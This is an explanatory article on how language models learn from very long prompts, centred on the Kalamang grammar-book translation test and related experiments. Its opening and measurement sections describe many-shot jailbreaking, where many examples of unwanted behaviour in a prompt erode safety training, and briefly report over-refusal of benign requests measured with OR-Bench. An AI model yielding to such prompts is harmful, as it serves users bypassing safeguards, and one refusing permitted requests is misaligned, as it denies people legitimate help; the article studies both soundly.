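# Learning languages and tasks from very long prompts, and whether this undoes safety training

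## What is learning from a prompt, and what is safety training?

In-context learning is when a language model does a task better because of material in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, without any change to the model itself. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, when prompts had room for only a limited number of examples. Since early 2024, some models have been able to take in several books at once, and researchers have used the extra room to study how much a model can learn from a prompt, including a language it has hardly encountered before. They have also studied a safety problem: enough examples of unwanted behaviour in a prompt can lead a model to continue that behaviour, although its developer trained it not to. Researchers call this override many-shot jailbreaking.

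### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word, or a single character. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that a token for Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

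The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) used to compute its output from its input. In pre-training, developers start with random weights, run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each batch adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. The weights come to encode grammar, facts, the habits of different kinds of writing and a good deal of French, because each helps predict the next token.

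The context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. This text includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far and usually the answer in progress. At the start of 2023 a window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a research summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a standard window of 128,000 tokens, a limited preview of 1 million and promising research results at 10 million. A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or seven novels (Willison, 2024). Windows had thus grown by a factor of 2,500 in a little over a year, though the 10-million-token window existed only in research systems.

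By November 2026, the usual context window for a leading model was a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for all four current Claude models, though some older ones stop at 200,000. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists about the same total for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 1 million for Google's four Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Google was previewing a window of roughly this size in early 2024.

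A window size is a maximum, and a model may not use all of it equally well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that performance tends to fall as the amount of text grows, which researchers call context rot. It is hard to say how far this still holds for the newest models. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Google claims a score of 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over 256,000 to one million tokens. However, this is the developer's own score on a single test.

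### Learning from the prompt, and learning by fine-tuning

Suppose a prompt consists of three word pairs and the start of a fourth: "cat – chat, dog – chien, bread – pain, milk –". A capable model will answer "lait". The prompt doesn't mention translation or French, but the three pairs make a French word by far the most likely next word. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) introduces in-context learning with much the same example, and lists summarization, arithmetic and reasoning among the other tasks that benefit from it.

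In this example the model already had the French word for milk in its weights, and the pairs only showed which of its abilities the user wanted. If the right-hand words came from a language absent from the training data, the model would have no way to guess the fourth word from three pairs. The prompt would also have to supply the knowledge, which means at least a word list and, for whole sentences, probably some grammar. The Kalamang test, in which models use a grammar book to translate a very small language of western New Guinea, is an attempt to create this situation.

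Some tasks also have a rule that becomes clear only from the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery used one to check that a model could still learn from its prompt. Each example was a row of sixteen ones and zeros followed by a row of sixteen labels, each "even" or "odd", and the prompt contained no instructions. In their preliminary trials, performance rose with the number of examples, up to a point.

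Researchers call each worked example in a prompt a shot, and "many-shot" means hundreds or thousands of them. The size of the context window limits how many shots a prompt can hold. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that 256 question-and-answer examples take about 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens each. At that length, a 4,000-token window holds 32 shots and a million-token window holds 8,000. The typical model of early 2023 had too small a window for researchers to study many-shot prompts of this kind.

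The other way to teach an already trained model something is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. For one of their runs, Ackerman and Panickssery assembled about 4,000 training examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on them once, using a single high-end graphics processor. They let every layer change, but in very small steps (a learning rate of 10⁻⁶), and afterwards they had to test whether the model had lost any of its other abilities. That job is modest by the standards of the field. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, 300 times as many, and fine-tuning a model that size takes far more hardware.

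A prompt needs no training run, but the user pays for it at every use. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and twice that for any prompt above 272,000 tokens, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $18 for the input alone. If the user has OpenAI store the processed prompt, the first call costs $22.50 and each later one about $1.80 for the stored part. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, so the longer request costs $4.50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Customers cannot always choose fine-tuning instead. OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-6 Astra, so anyone outside the company who wants to teach that model something has to do it through the text the model receives.

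The methods differ most in how long their effects last. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affects its behavior in every later conversation, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so its effects end with the conversation. Some products work around this by letting the model write notes to a file that it can read later. Anthropic reported that this kind of file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved the older Opus 4.8's. The notes are still only text, so they affect the model only when they are loaded back into its context window.

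### Safety training

Pre-training alone does not produce an assistant. A pre-trained model given a question may answer it or may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common in its training text. It may also continue abusive text as readily as harmless text. Developers therefore fine-tune the model before releasing it, usually in two stages.

The first stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests and good answers to them, then trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pre-training. When a request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal.

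In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward. The scorer is often a second model trained on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Unlike imitation, this lets the developer correct mistakes the model actually makes, including ones nobody thought to cover in the written examples. Safety training is the part of both stages that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and to behave well more generally, for instance by not insulting users.

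Both stages rely on a format that divides a conversation into roles. The system message usually comes from whoever deploys the model and sets ground rules. User messages come from the person in the conversation, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Some models have another role for the output of tools such as a search engine. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and the model learns to treat the roles differently, as Ackerman and Panickssery explain. System messages in training never contain harmful instructions, and the training examples show the model following them. User messages can contain anything, including typos, rude words and harmful requests. Training is meant to improve the assistant messages, which in the training examples usually stay within the developer's limits.

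A chat is still one sequence of tokens, and the model still predicts the next token. The roles affect the output because the model has learned what text tends to follow each marker. This tendency is strong but not guaranteed, and it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion. It too is ordinary text, and it appears because training has made it the likeliest continuation after a harmful request. Training can miss the mark in both directions. OR-Bench, a collection of test requests from which Ackerman and Panickssery drew 400, contains some that a model ought to refuse and others that merely look dangerous, and that models have often refused by mistake. A developer who measured only the first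 kind could get a perfect score from a model that refused everything. (Companies also place separate filters around their models, which inspect or alter the text that goes in. Those are defences, but they are not safety training in the sense used here.)

### Measuring a change before it shows

To find out whether a prompt has weakened a refusal, the obvious method is to ask for answers and count the bad ones. Much of the research instead uses the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to a particular answer:

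NLL = −ln p

| Probability of the answer | NLL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 |

A lower NLL means a likelier answer, and every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. Most answers have many tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

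NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about one in a million and an NLL of 13.9. Researchers often divide the NLL by the number of tokens so that long answers don't look worse just for being long. Here that gives 0.69 again. Pre-training reduces this same per-token figure, averaged over ordinary text.

NLL can detect changes that counting answers would miss. If an unwanted answer has a probability of 0.001, a tester who draws 100 answers has roughly a 10% chance of seeing it. If examples in the prompt raise that probability to 0.005, 100 draws will still miss it about 61% of the time, so the tester may well count zero both before and after and conclude that the examples did nothing. The NLL, however, falls from 6.9 to 5.3. It doesn't depend on which answers happen to be drawn, because the tester runs the unwanted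 answer itself through the model and adds up the logarithms. Counting is even less sensitive when the software always picks the most likely token, as Ackerman and Panickssery's did when they collected answers for grading, because the output doesn't change until some token of the unwanted answer becomes the most likely. With NLL, researchers can track the change before that point and estimate from the curve what would happen with more examples than the context window holds.

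NLL is limited because it measures the probability of only one particular wording. A model could give a low probability to the exact text in the test and still misbehave using different words. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore treat NLL as a proxy for the chance of bad behaviour, and they also had two other language models judge whether the answers their model actually produced were appropriate.

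In these terms, safety training raises the NLL of certain answers by changing the model's weights before anyone uses it. Examples in a prompt, which the user supplies just before the model replies, can lower the NLL of an answer without changing the weights, as the three word pairs did for "lait". This raises the question of whether a prompt that can teach a model something new can also undo its safety training.

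## Can a model translate a language it knows only from its prompt?

To find out how much a model can learn from a prompt alone, researchers need a language that hardly appears on the internet. Researchers have found web text in only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, according to Ruder's newsletter article *True Zero-shot MT* (early 2024). But linguists have described many of the others, and more than half of all languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024). A model that could learn to translate from such books would be useful for thousands of languages with too little text for ordinary training.

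### The Kalamang test

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a test of this ability called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). It uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Kalamang is written in the Latin alphabet, which makes it easy to process, and it has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't rely on a similar language from its training data. Most of the material comes from the linguist Eline Visser, who helped create the test and published a Kalamang dictionary in 2020 and a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022. The Kalamang-speaking community gave permission.

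The prompt can contain the grammar, a word list and 375 sentences paired with their translations, followed by one new sentence to translate into Kalamang or into English. The test has 50 such sentences for each direction. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on more compact ways to store long prompts, reports that Tanzer and colleagues also prepared shorter extracts from the grammar book. One, of about 50,000 tokens, has an overview chapter, a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) and the complete word list. Another, of about 100,000 tokens, has the chapters that the team considered most important for translation.

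For comparison, Tanzer learned Kalamang himself. He spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, then worked through the test over several weeks, looking things up in the parallel sentences and on the internet. In the first round of results, all the language models did worse than Tanzer, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest, according to Ruder.

In February 2024, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in Google's *Our next-generation model* that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a Kalamang grammar in its prompt, had learned to translate from English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also posted about the result. Google's technical report argued that Kalamang had virtually no presence on the web, so the model had to rely on its prompt. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini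 1.5 Pro Launch* (2024) reports that one sceptic asked whether any of the 200 people who could judge the translations had done so.

The human rater was the same person who had supplied the human translations. He was not fluent in Kalamang, and he rated his own work along with the model's, which Aycock and colleagues point out could bias the result. They also note that he could learn from the test sentences as he went, whereas a model starts afresh with each one. That would have made him harder for the model to match, so the flaws don't all favour Google. But the claim was narrower than it may have sounded, because it compared the model with only one beginner, translating in one direction, and compared neither of them with a Kalamang speaker.

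### What a score of 45 means

Hardly anyone can judge a Kalamang translation by reading it, so most results are chrF scores, which are computed automatically and range from 0 to 100. chrF measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation written in advance. Suppose the reference is "the dog ate the fish" and a model produces "a dog eats the fish". chrF ignores the spaces and compares every run of one to six characters in the two sentences. The four-character runs they share are "thef", "hefi", "efis" and "fish".

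| Length of run | Runs in the translation | Runs in the reference | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 2 |

For each length, the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference is the precision. Its average over the six lengths, P, is 0.463. The share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation is the recall, and its average, R, is 0.430. The final score gives recall more weight:

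chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R) = 43.6

A translation with the wrong article and tense can score about 45 and still be understandable. An average of 45 over a whole test can also come from a mixture of very good translations and useless ones. Scores near 10 mean very little, because any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters.

chrF can also be badly wrong about meaning. "The fish ate the dog" scores 75 against the same reference, far above the better translation. A variant called chrF++ adds matching words and word pairs to the count, and Aycock and colleagues prefer it because it takes some account of word order. It doesn't help here. The reversed sentence gets 78 on chrF++, since all five words and three of the four word pairs match. Over many sentences such accidents matter less, but a gain of a few points need not mean that the translations have become more accurate.

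### Scores since Gemini 1.5

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax published *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report on its own long-context models, with Kalamang scores for six models. The prompt with half the book had about 81,000 tokens and the one with the whole book about 133,000. Both also contained the 375 parallel sentences. These are the chrF scores for translation from English into Kalamang:

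| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.90 | 54.30 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.22 | 53.62 | 55.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.79 | 53.68 | 57.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.20 | 49.50 | 53.30 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.55 | 48.48 | 45.94 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.74 | 51.60 |

The whole book was too long for GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens, but every model gained more than 30 points from half of it. This is good evidence that the prompt supplied most of what the models needed, whatever they had learned in training. By early 2025 the ability was no longer limited to Google's models, since models from five companies had it to a similar degree.

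For translation into English, MiniMax used BLEURT, in which a separate trained model rates how close a translation is to the reference. BLEURT scores can't be compared with chrF scores, but the pattern is much the same except for Qwen-Long. Its score rose from 30.13 without material to 53.14 with half the book, then fell to 32.15 with the whole book. Its score for translation from English fell by only 2.5 points, so the prompt's length alone doesn't explain the drop.

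MiniMax also ran the test repeatedly while training its model on longer and longer texts, up to a million tokens. According to *MiniMax-01*, the score for translation into Kalamang improved gradually over this period. This suggests that training on long texts develops a model's ability to learn from what is in its window, and that a large window alone is not enough. But the total amount of training text was also growing, so the length of the texts may not be the only cause.

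Meta reported scores for two Llama 4 models, which it released in April 2025 (Willison, *Llama 4*). Meta's *Llama 4* page gives the larger model, Maverick, 54.0 for translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with the whole book. The smaller model, Scout, scored 42.2 and 39.7. For translation into English, Maverick scored 46.4 and 46.7, and Scout scored 36.6 and 36.3. The model card in Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists the scores in both directions as chrF. Scout's window holds 10 million tokens, about 75 times the length of MiniMax's whole-book prompt, yet Scout did worse than every model in MiniMax's half-book column. Once the material fits, other features of a model matter more than the size of its window.

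Published scores are hard to find for the leading models of 2026, which may well score higher. Researchers still use the test, but mostly to compare methods. For example, *SIEVE* (2026) describes how to train a model on instructions and reference material so that it no longer needs them in the prompt, and uses the 50,000-token extract with the parallel sentences.

### Why half the book can be enough

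Models did not consistently translate into Kalamang better with a whole grammar book than with half of one, which seems odd. Of the seven models with scores for both, three did better with the whole book, three did worse, and MiniMax-Text-01's two scores differed by no more than 0.2 points.

Noise may partly explain the gaps between half the book and the whole book. Aycock and colleagues criticize the test sets as small, with short and easy sentences. If the scores for single sentences have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a plausible guess, the average of 50 sentences has a standard error of 2.8 points. Most of the gaps between half the book and the whole book are about that size. The gaps between no material and half the book are more than ten times as large, so the main finding holds.

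Both of MiniMax's prompts included the parallel sentences, so the half-book prompt contained more than half of the useful material. The choice of chapters may also have helped. Tanzer and colleagues prepared extracts from the parts of the book they expected to be most useful, and the 50,000-token extract keeps the entire word list. It isn't clear whether MiniMax and Meta used these extracts for their half-book prompts, but anyone shortening a grammar book for use in translation would have little reason to keep the chapter on speech sounds.

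Translation quality seems to depend heavily on how many of the needed words appear in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on all 100 test sentences with many different prompts. They counted how many of the distinct words in the test appeared in each prompt, and found that the chrF++ score rose with this count in a nearly straight line. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 11.0 with no material, 29.1 with a word list of about 9,000 tokens, and 34.4 with the whole book, which is about 100,000 tokens by the same count. The word list thus gave more than three-quarters of the gain with less than a tenth of the text. Once a prompt covers most of the vocabulary, further chapters add little unless the model also learns from the grammatical explanations.

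Extra text can also do harm through context rot. Aycock and colleagues suggest that Gemini had more trouble finding the few lines relevant to the sentence it was translating, which would partly explain why the full book was such an inefficient way to teach it. Visser's book would also be hard for a human to learn from, because she wrote it to describe the language for other linguists and it has no lessons or exercises.

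### Languages the model already knows a little

The results look quite different for languages with some presence in the training data. Aycock and colleagues repeated their experiment with Nepali and with Guarani, a language of Paraguay, using a grammar of each and 1,012 test sentences. These are Gemini 1.5 Flash's chrF++ scores:

| Direction | No material | Whole grammar book |
|---|---|---|
| English to Nepali | 42.5 | 42.6 |
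| Nepali to English | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| English to Guarani | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Guarani to English | 41.3 | 38.7 |

The book made no real difference for Nepali and lowered both scores for Guarani. Aycock and colleagues think the model had less to gain because it was already competent in these languages. That fits Nepali well, but Guarani less so, because a starting score of 26.6 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The long prompt may have distracted the model in the Guarani test.

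Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked on endangered languages and gave the model more help: a breakdown of each word into its parts, a dictionary, and a grammar summary written by a language model. Aycock and colleagues report that the passages from the grammar book improved results only slightly over the dictionary alone. The benefit is clearest when the model starts out knowing almost nothing of the language, and much of it comes from the vocabulary. The large improvement on Kalamang therefore doesn't mean that a grammar book in the prompt would help with every language.

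### How does anyone know that a language is new to a model?

Developers train models on so much text that outsiders, and often the developers themselves, can't easily tell what is in it. Ruder thought most models had probably been trained on some data in most of the languages available on the web. Kalamang is a better choice than most languages, but its grammar and dictionary were published before the test existed, and the test has been public since 2023, so any later model could have been trained on all three.

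*MiniMax-01* reports that MiniMax searched its training data and found very little text related to Kalamang. Its model also had the lowest score without Kalamang material in the prompt, 6.0, and the company supposed that the other models had probably seen more Kalamang. That is possible, but a low starting score also makes a model's improvement look larger, and MiniMax-Text-01 had the largest improvement in the table, 45.7 points, just ahead of GPT-4o's 44.4. The company had an interest in this explanation and could not inspect its competitors' data.

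The scores without material limit how much the models could have known. A model that had properly learned Kalamang in training would score well above 20 with no help. But low scores can't rule out that a model saw the grammar once in training and can't use it until a prompt brings back the context, in which case the book would be partly a reminder. Researchers can at least avoid leaking test questions into future training data, and the 2026 paper *SIEVE* leaves out example questions from the Kalamang test for this reason.

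The same problem affects better-known languages. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) is a study of translation by Claude 3 Opus, which did better than other language models on languages with little text. The researchers found evidence that the model had seen FLORES-200, a widely used collection of test sentences, during training. They then made new test sets, and Claude's translations into English were still good. Its ability was real, but the standard test could not have shown that by itself. (The Nepali and Guarani sentences above also come from a FLORES test set, though the evidence of leakage concerns Claude and not Gemini.)

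Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing a language. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) wrote grammars that each define a pair of formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings built by exact rules and designed to imitate features of real grammar. The model gets the rules in its prompt and has to convert a string from one language into the other. These languages can't have been in its training data, and there is always an exact right answer, so chrF is unnecessary. However, a formal language leaves out much of what makes translation hard, such as words with several meanings.

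### What invented languages show about prior knowledge

Existing constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon, are a middle option. They have real vocabularies and communities of users, but differ in how much they borrow from natural languages. Interlingua, for example, has "libere e equal" for "free and equal", which anyone who knows English and a little Italian can guess. Others, such as Klingon and Kotava, have words that their creators made up. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected sentences and vocabulary for 21 constructed languages and tested 12 models.

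With no material in the prompt, the ten openly available models averaged 35.2 chrF++ when translating the languages with borrowed words into English, and 14.5 for those with invented words. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, scored 68.3 from Interlingua into English without any help, much higher than the scores for Kalamang with a whole book in the prompt. The Kalamang test needed a language with no widely spoken relatives because a model can do well on a language it has rarely seen if it knows related ones.

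Jeong and colleagues also estimated how much the models had been exposed to each language in training. They counted how often eight-token sequences from their own collection appeared in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is open to search. For the languages with borrowed words, scores rose with exposure, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two translation directions. For those with invented words, scores were about the same regardless of exposure. This is weak evidence, because there were so few languages and the counts come from only one model's training data. Still, the results suggest that a model can be trained on some text in a language without learning the language. A few pages of Kalamang in the training data might therefore have had little effect on the scores, which makes the Kalamang results somewhat easier to trust.

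In a small experiment in the same study, Jeong and colleagues prompted models with the vocabulary entry spelled most like each word in the test sentence. Qwen3.5-9B's translations into English improved by an average of 9.8 points for languages with invented words and 5.1 points for those with borrowed words. For OLMo-2-13B, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2 points. Supplying vocabulary helped more when the model had no prior knowledge of the words, as one would expect from the results for Kalamang and Nepali. The entry with the closest spelling can be the wrong one, so a carefully chosen dictionary might help more.

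Fine-tuning improved translation far more than these word lists did. When Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about a million tokens of translations to and from Klingon, its score for translation into English rose from 9.7 to 55.4. The two methods used very different amounts of material, so this doesn't show how prompting and training compare in general. With only a word list, though, the model was still far from translating an unfamiliar language well.

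## Does the model learn from the grammar or from the example sentences?

A linguist's grammar book explains how a language works and illustrates the explanations with translated sentences. If a model translates better with the book in its prompt, it may be applying the explanations or borrowing words and patterns from the translated sentences. Linguists who describe endangered languages have limited time, so it matters which part of their work a model can use. The answer also affects what people can fairly mean when they say a model learned a language from a book.

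### Splitting the Kalamang grammar

Aycock and colleagues investigated this by cutting Visser's Kalamang grammar in two. They put the example sentences in one file, along with translated words and phrases that they could pick out by their formatting, and everything else in another. An example in the book usually has three lines:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Kalamang | bal se sor=at koraru |
| Gloss | dog IAM fish=OBJ bite |
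| English | The dog has bitten the fish. |

The gloss gives the meaning or function of each part of a word. IAM stands for a marker that means roughly "already", and OBJ shows that the ending *=at* marks the fish as the object. The explanations are in ordinary prose. In one, Visser says that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village", and takes the ending *=at* when it is the last word in the object of a sentence.

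The examples made up 18% of the book's tokens. Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately, and also tried tidied lists of about 1,200 example sentences with and without glosses. These are the chrF++ scores on the 100 test sentences:

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
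| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Tidied examples with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Tidied examples without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Five similar examples per word | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations are more than four times as long as the examples but helped much less in both directions. Adding them to the printed examples raised Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang by 3.6 points and lowered its score for translating into English by 0.3. Aycock and colleagues report a gain of only 0.7 points into Kalamang because they compare the whole book with the tidied, glossed examples for that direction. Even 3.6 points is a small gain on a test of 100 sentences, and Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations add no significant advantage.

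The explanations alone doubled Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang, from 11.0 to 22.6. But Gemini may have used them largely to look up words rather than to learn grammar. They give the English meanings of many Kalamang words, as with *leng* above, and contain 35% of the distinct Kalamang words in the test, compared with 41% for the printed examples.

The best score for translating into Kalamang using only the book's material came from the shortest prompt. For each word in the sentence to be translated, a program picked the five example sentences that had the longest common subsequence with that word, meaning the longest series of letters that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. The prompts contained only these examples and averaged about 850 tokens, less than 1% of the book's length. Gemini scored 38.9 with these prompts and 26.6 with the full list of example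 sentences, without glosses.

Aycock and colleagues attribute most of these differences to how much of the test's vocabulary each prompt contained. This accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang across 17 prompts, but that figure overstates the relation because three of the prompts contained no Kalamang. Among the other 14, vocabulary accounts for only about 57% of the variation, based on the published figures. How easily the model can find what it needs also matters a good deal, since the full list of sentences and the five-per-word selection both cover 46% of the vocabulary but their scores differ by 12 points. Adding glosses to the list raised the score by 7 points for translation into Kalamang, but did not raise it for translation into English. Glosses are a form of grammatical analysis, but they may help simply by showing which Kalamang word matches which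 English one.

The explanations also seem to be why the whole book lowered Gemini's scores for Guarani. The explanations alone lowered the score for translating into Guarani by 7.3 points and into English by 6.8, while the examples alone changed both scores by less than a point.

A much smaller model also did well without any grammatical explanations. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book, but was weaker into English, at 28.6 against Gemini's 34.4. Adding 400 more sentence pairs to its training data raised its scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English. A model can evidently score in the mid-thirties on this test without reading any grammatical rules, so Gemini's 34.4 doesn't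 prove that it used them.

### Tasks that depend more on grammar

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, since chrF++ scores depend mostly on getting the words right. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two other tasks with the same split of the book.

In the first test, Gemini had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with its words out of order. Guessing would get 50% right, and Gemini got at least 99% right on the English versions. When the altered sentence had two neighbouring words swapped, Gemini did similarly poorly with all the Kalamang prompts, scoring about 7 points higher than with no material. When all the words were shuffled, it scored up to 18 points higher with the book's examples than with its explanations. It never did better with the whole book than with the examples alone.

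Gemini did best when the prompt combined the examples with a list of grammatical features from Grambank, a database in which linguists code languages by a fixed set of questions. One entry, for instance, records that Kalamang has no definite article and English has one. This combination beat the examples alone by up to 3 points and the whole book by up to 8. (No one on the team speaks Kalamang, so some of the altered sentences may have been grammatical.)

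The second task was to write the gloss for a Kalamang sentence. Gemini labelled 21.0% of the morphemes correctly with the explanations, 40.1% with the whole book and 45.4% with the examples. Adding the feature list to the examples gave 46.1%, slightly better than any model the team had trained specially for glossing. With only 97 test sentences, a gain of 0.7 points over the examples could easily be due to chance. Aycock and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model can use grammatical information if it comes in a suitable form, but the gains are too small to prove much. It is clearer that Visser's explanations did not help, even on tasks about grammar.

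### Learning rules in a disguised language

The Kalamang experiments can't fully separate rules from examples, because the explanations contain vocabulary and the book may be hard to follow without the examples. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) avoided this problem in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* by testing GPT-4o-mini on French and Latin in cipher.

Each cipher replaces every letter consistently, either with another letter or with a pair of letters. A cipher might turn *cheval*, "horse", into *tpogmiz*, and *chevaux*, "horses", into *tpogmiad*. The words no longer look French, but they still follow the French rule for plurals, with the ending *-miz* changing to *-miad*. For half of the French test items, Marmonier and colleagues also reversed the order of the letters, so that endings became beginnings, and rewrote the grammar to match. Each of the 1,400 test items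 had its own cipher. The team tried a few on larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none could decipher them.

The model always received dictionary entries for the words it needed. One version of the prompt added relevant passages from a grammar, and another added only the translated examples from those passages. Since the grammar passages included the same examples, any advantage they gave had to come from the explanations. The team mostly counted a translation as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, though it gave half marks if the only mistake was an adjective on the wrong side of its noun, and ignored word order in Latin. The table shows the percentage correct for translation into the disguised language, when the model reasoned step by step before answering:

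| What the translation involves | Examples | Grammar passages | Grammar passages, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French plural nouns | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Masculine nouns with adjectives | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Feminine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| French verb forms | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| French verbs with plural nouns | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Latin sentences (average of four types) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

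With only the dictionary, the model got nothing right. The jump from 15% to 66% for plurals is good evidence that it could apply a rule it had just read, because most of the test words didn't appear in the grammar passages. But it did much worse when a sentence needed more than one rule. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so for a feminine noun the model had to form the feminine before it could form the plural. This extra step lowered the score from 31% to 3%.

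For the last column, Marmonier and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on thousands of examples, most with step-by-step solutions, all in other ciphers of French. The fine-tuned model handled even long French sentences well, but it still needed the grammar passages, averaging only 1.4% with the example sentences alone. It did no better on Latin, which was not in the fine-tuning data, and its average for translating disguised Latin into English fell from about 10% to about 1%. Fine-tuning had made it much better at applying the kinds of rules French has, but had not taught it to apply the rules of any grammar it is given.

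Explanations helped in this experiment but not with Kalamang, probably in large part because the tests differed. Gemini had to find the relevant lines in a whole book, whereas GPT-4o-mini received the right passages and dictionary entries. Marmonier and colleagues call such perfect dictionary lookup science fiction. The scoring also differed. A translation with one wrong ending counts as wrong if only an exact match is accepted, but the same error lowers a chrF++ score only a little. If Visser's explanations had taught Gemini some correct endings, its score would therefore have risen only slightly.

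### A complete grammar in the prompt

The formal languages that Petty and colleagues invented have grammars that fit entirely in the prompt, and the prompt contains no example translations. Each grammar is a synchronous context-free grammar, a set of rules that each build a phrase in two languages at once. Petty and colleagues illustrate the idea with five rules for a fragment of English and Japanese, where NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and VB for verb:

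| Rule | Symbol | English side | Japanese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence | NP VP | NP VP |
| 2 | VP | VB NP | NP VB |
| 3 | NP | I | watashi wa |
| 4 | NP | the box | hako wo |
| 5 | VB | open | akemasu |

To translate "I open the box", one first uses rule 1 to divide the sentence into a noun phrase, "I", and a verb phrase, "open the box". Rule 2 then divides the verb phrase into a verb, "open", and a noun phrase, "the box". On the Japanese side, rule 1 keeps the noun phrase before the verb phrase, but rule 2 puts the verb last, so the order is NP, NP, VB. Rules 3, 4 and 5 supply the words, giving "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The five rules allow only four English sentences. One of these is "the box open I", because either noun phrase can fill either position.

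In the real tests, all the words were new. One prompt contained a few dozen rules and the sentence "sirlob rofxew livhuj". In that grammar, the second language puts the object first and the subject last, so the correct translation is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj".
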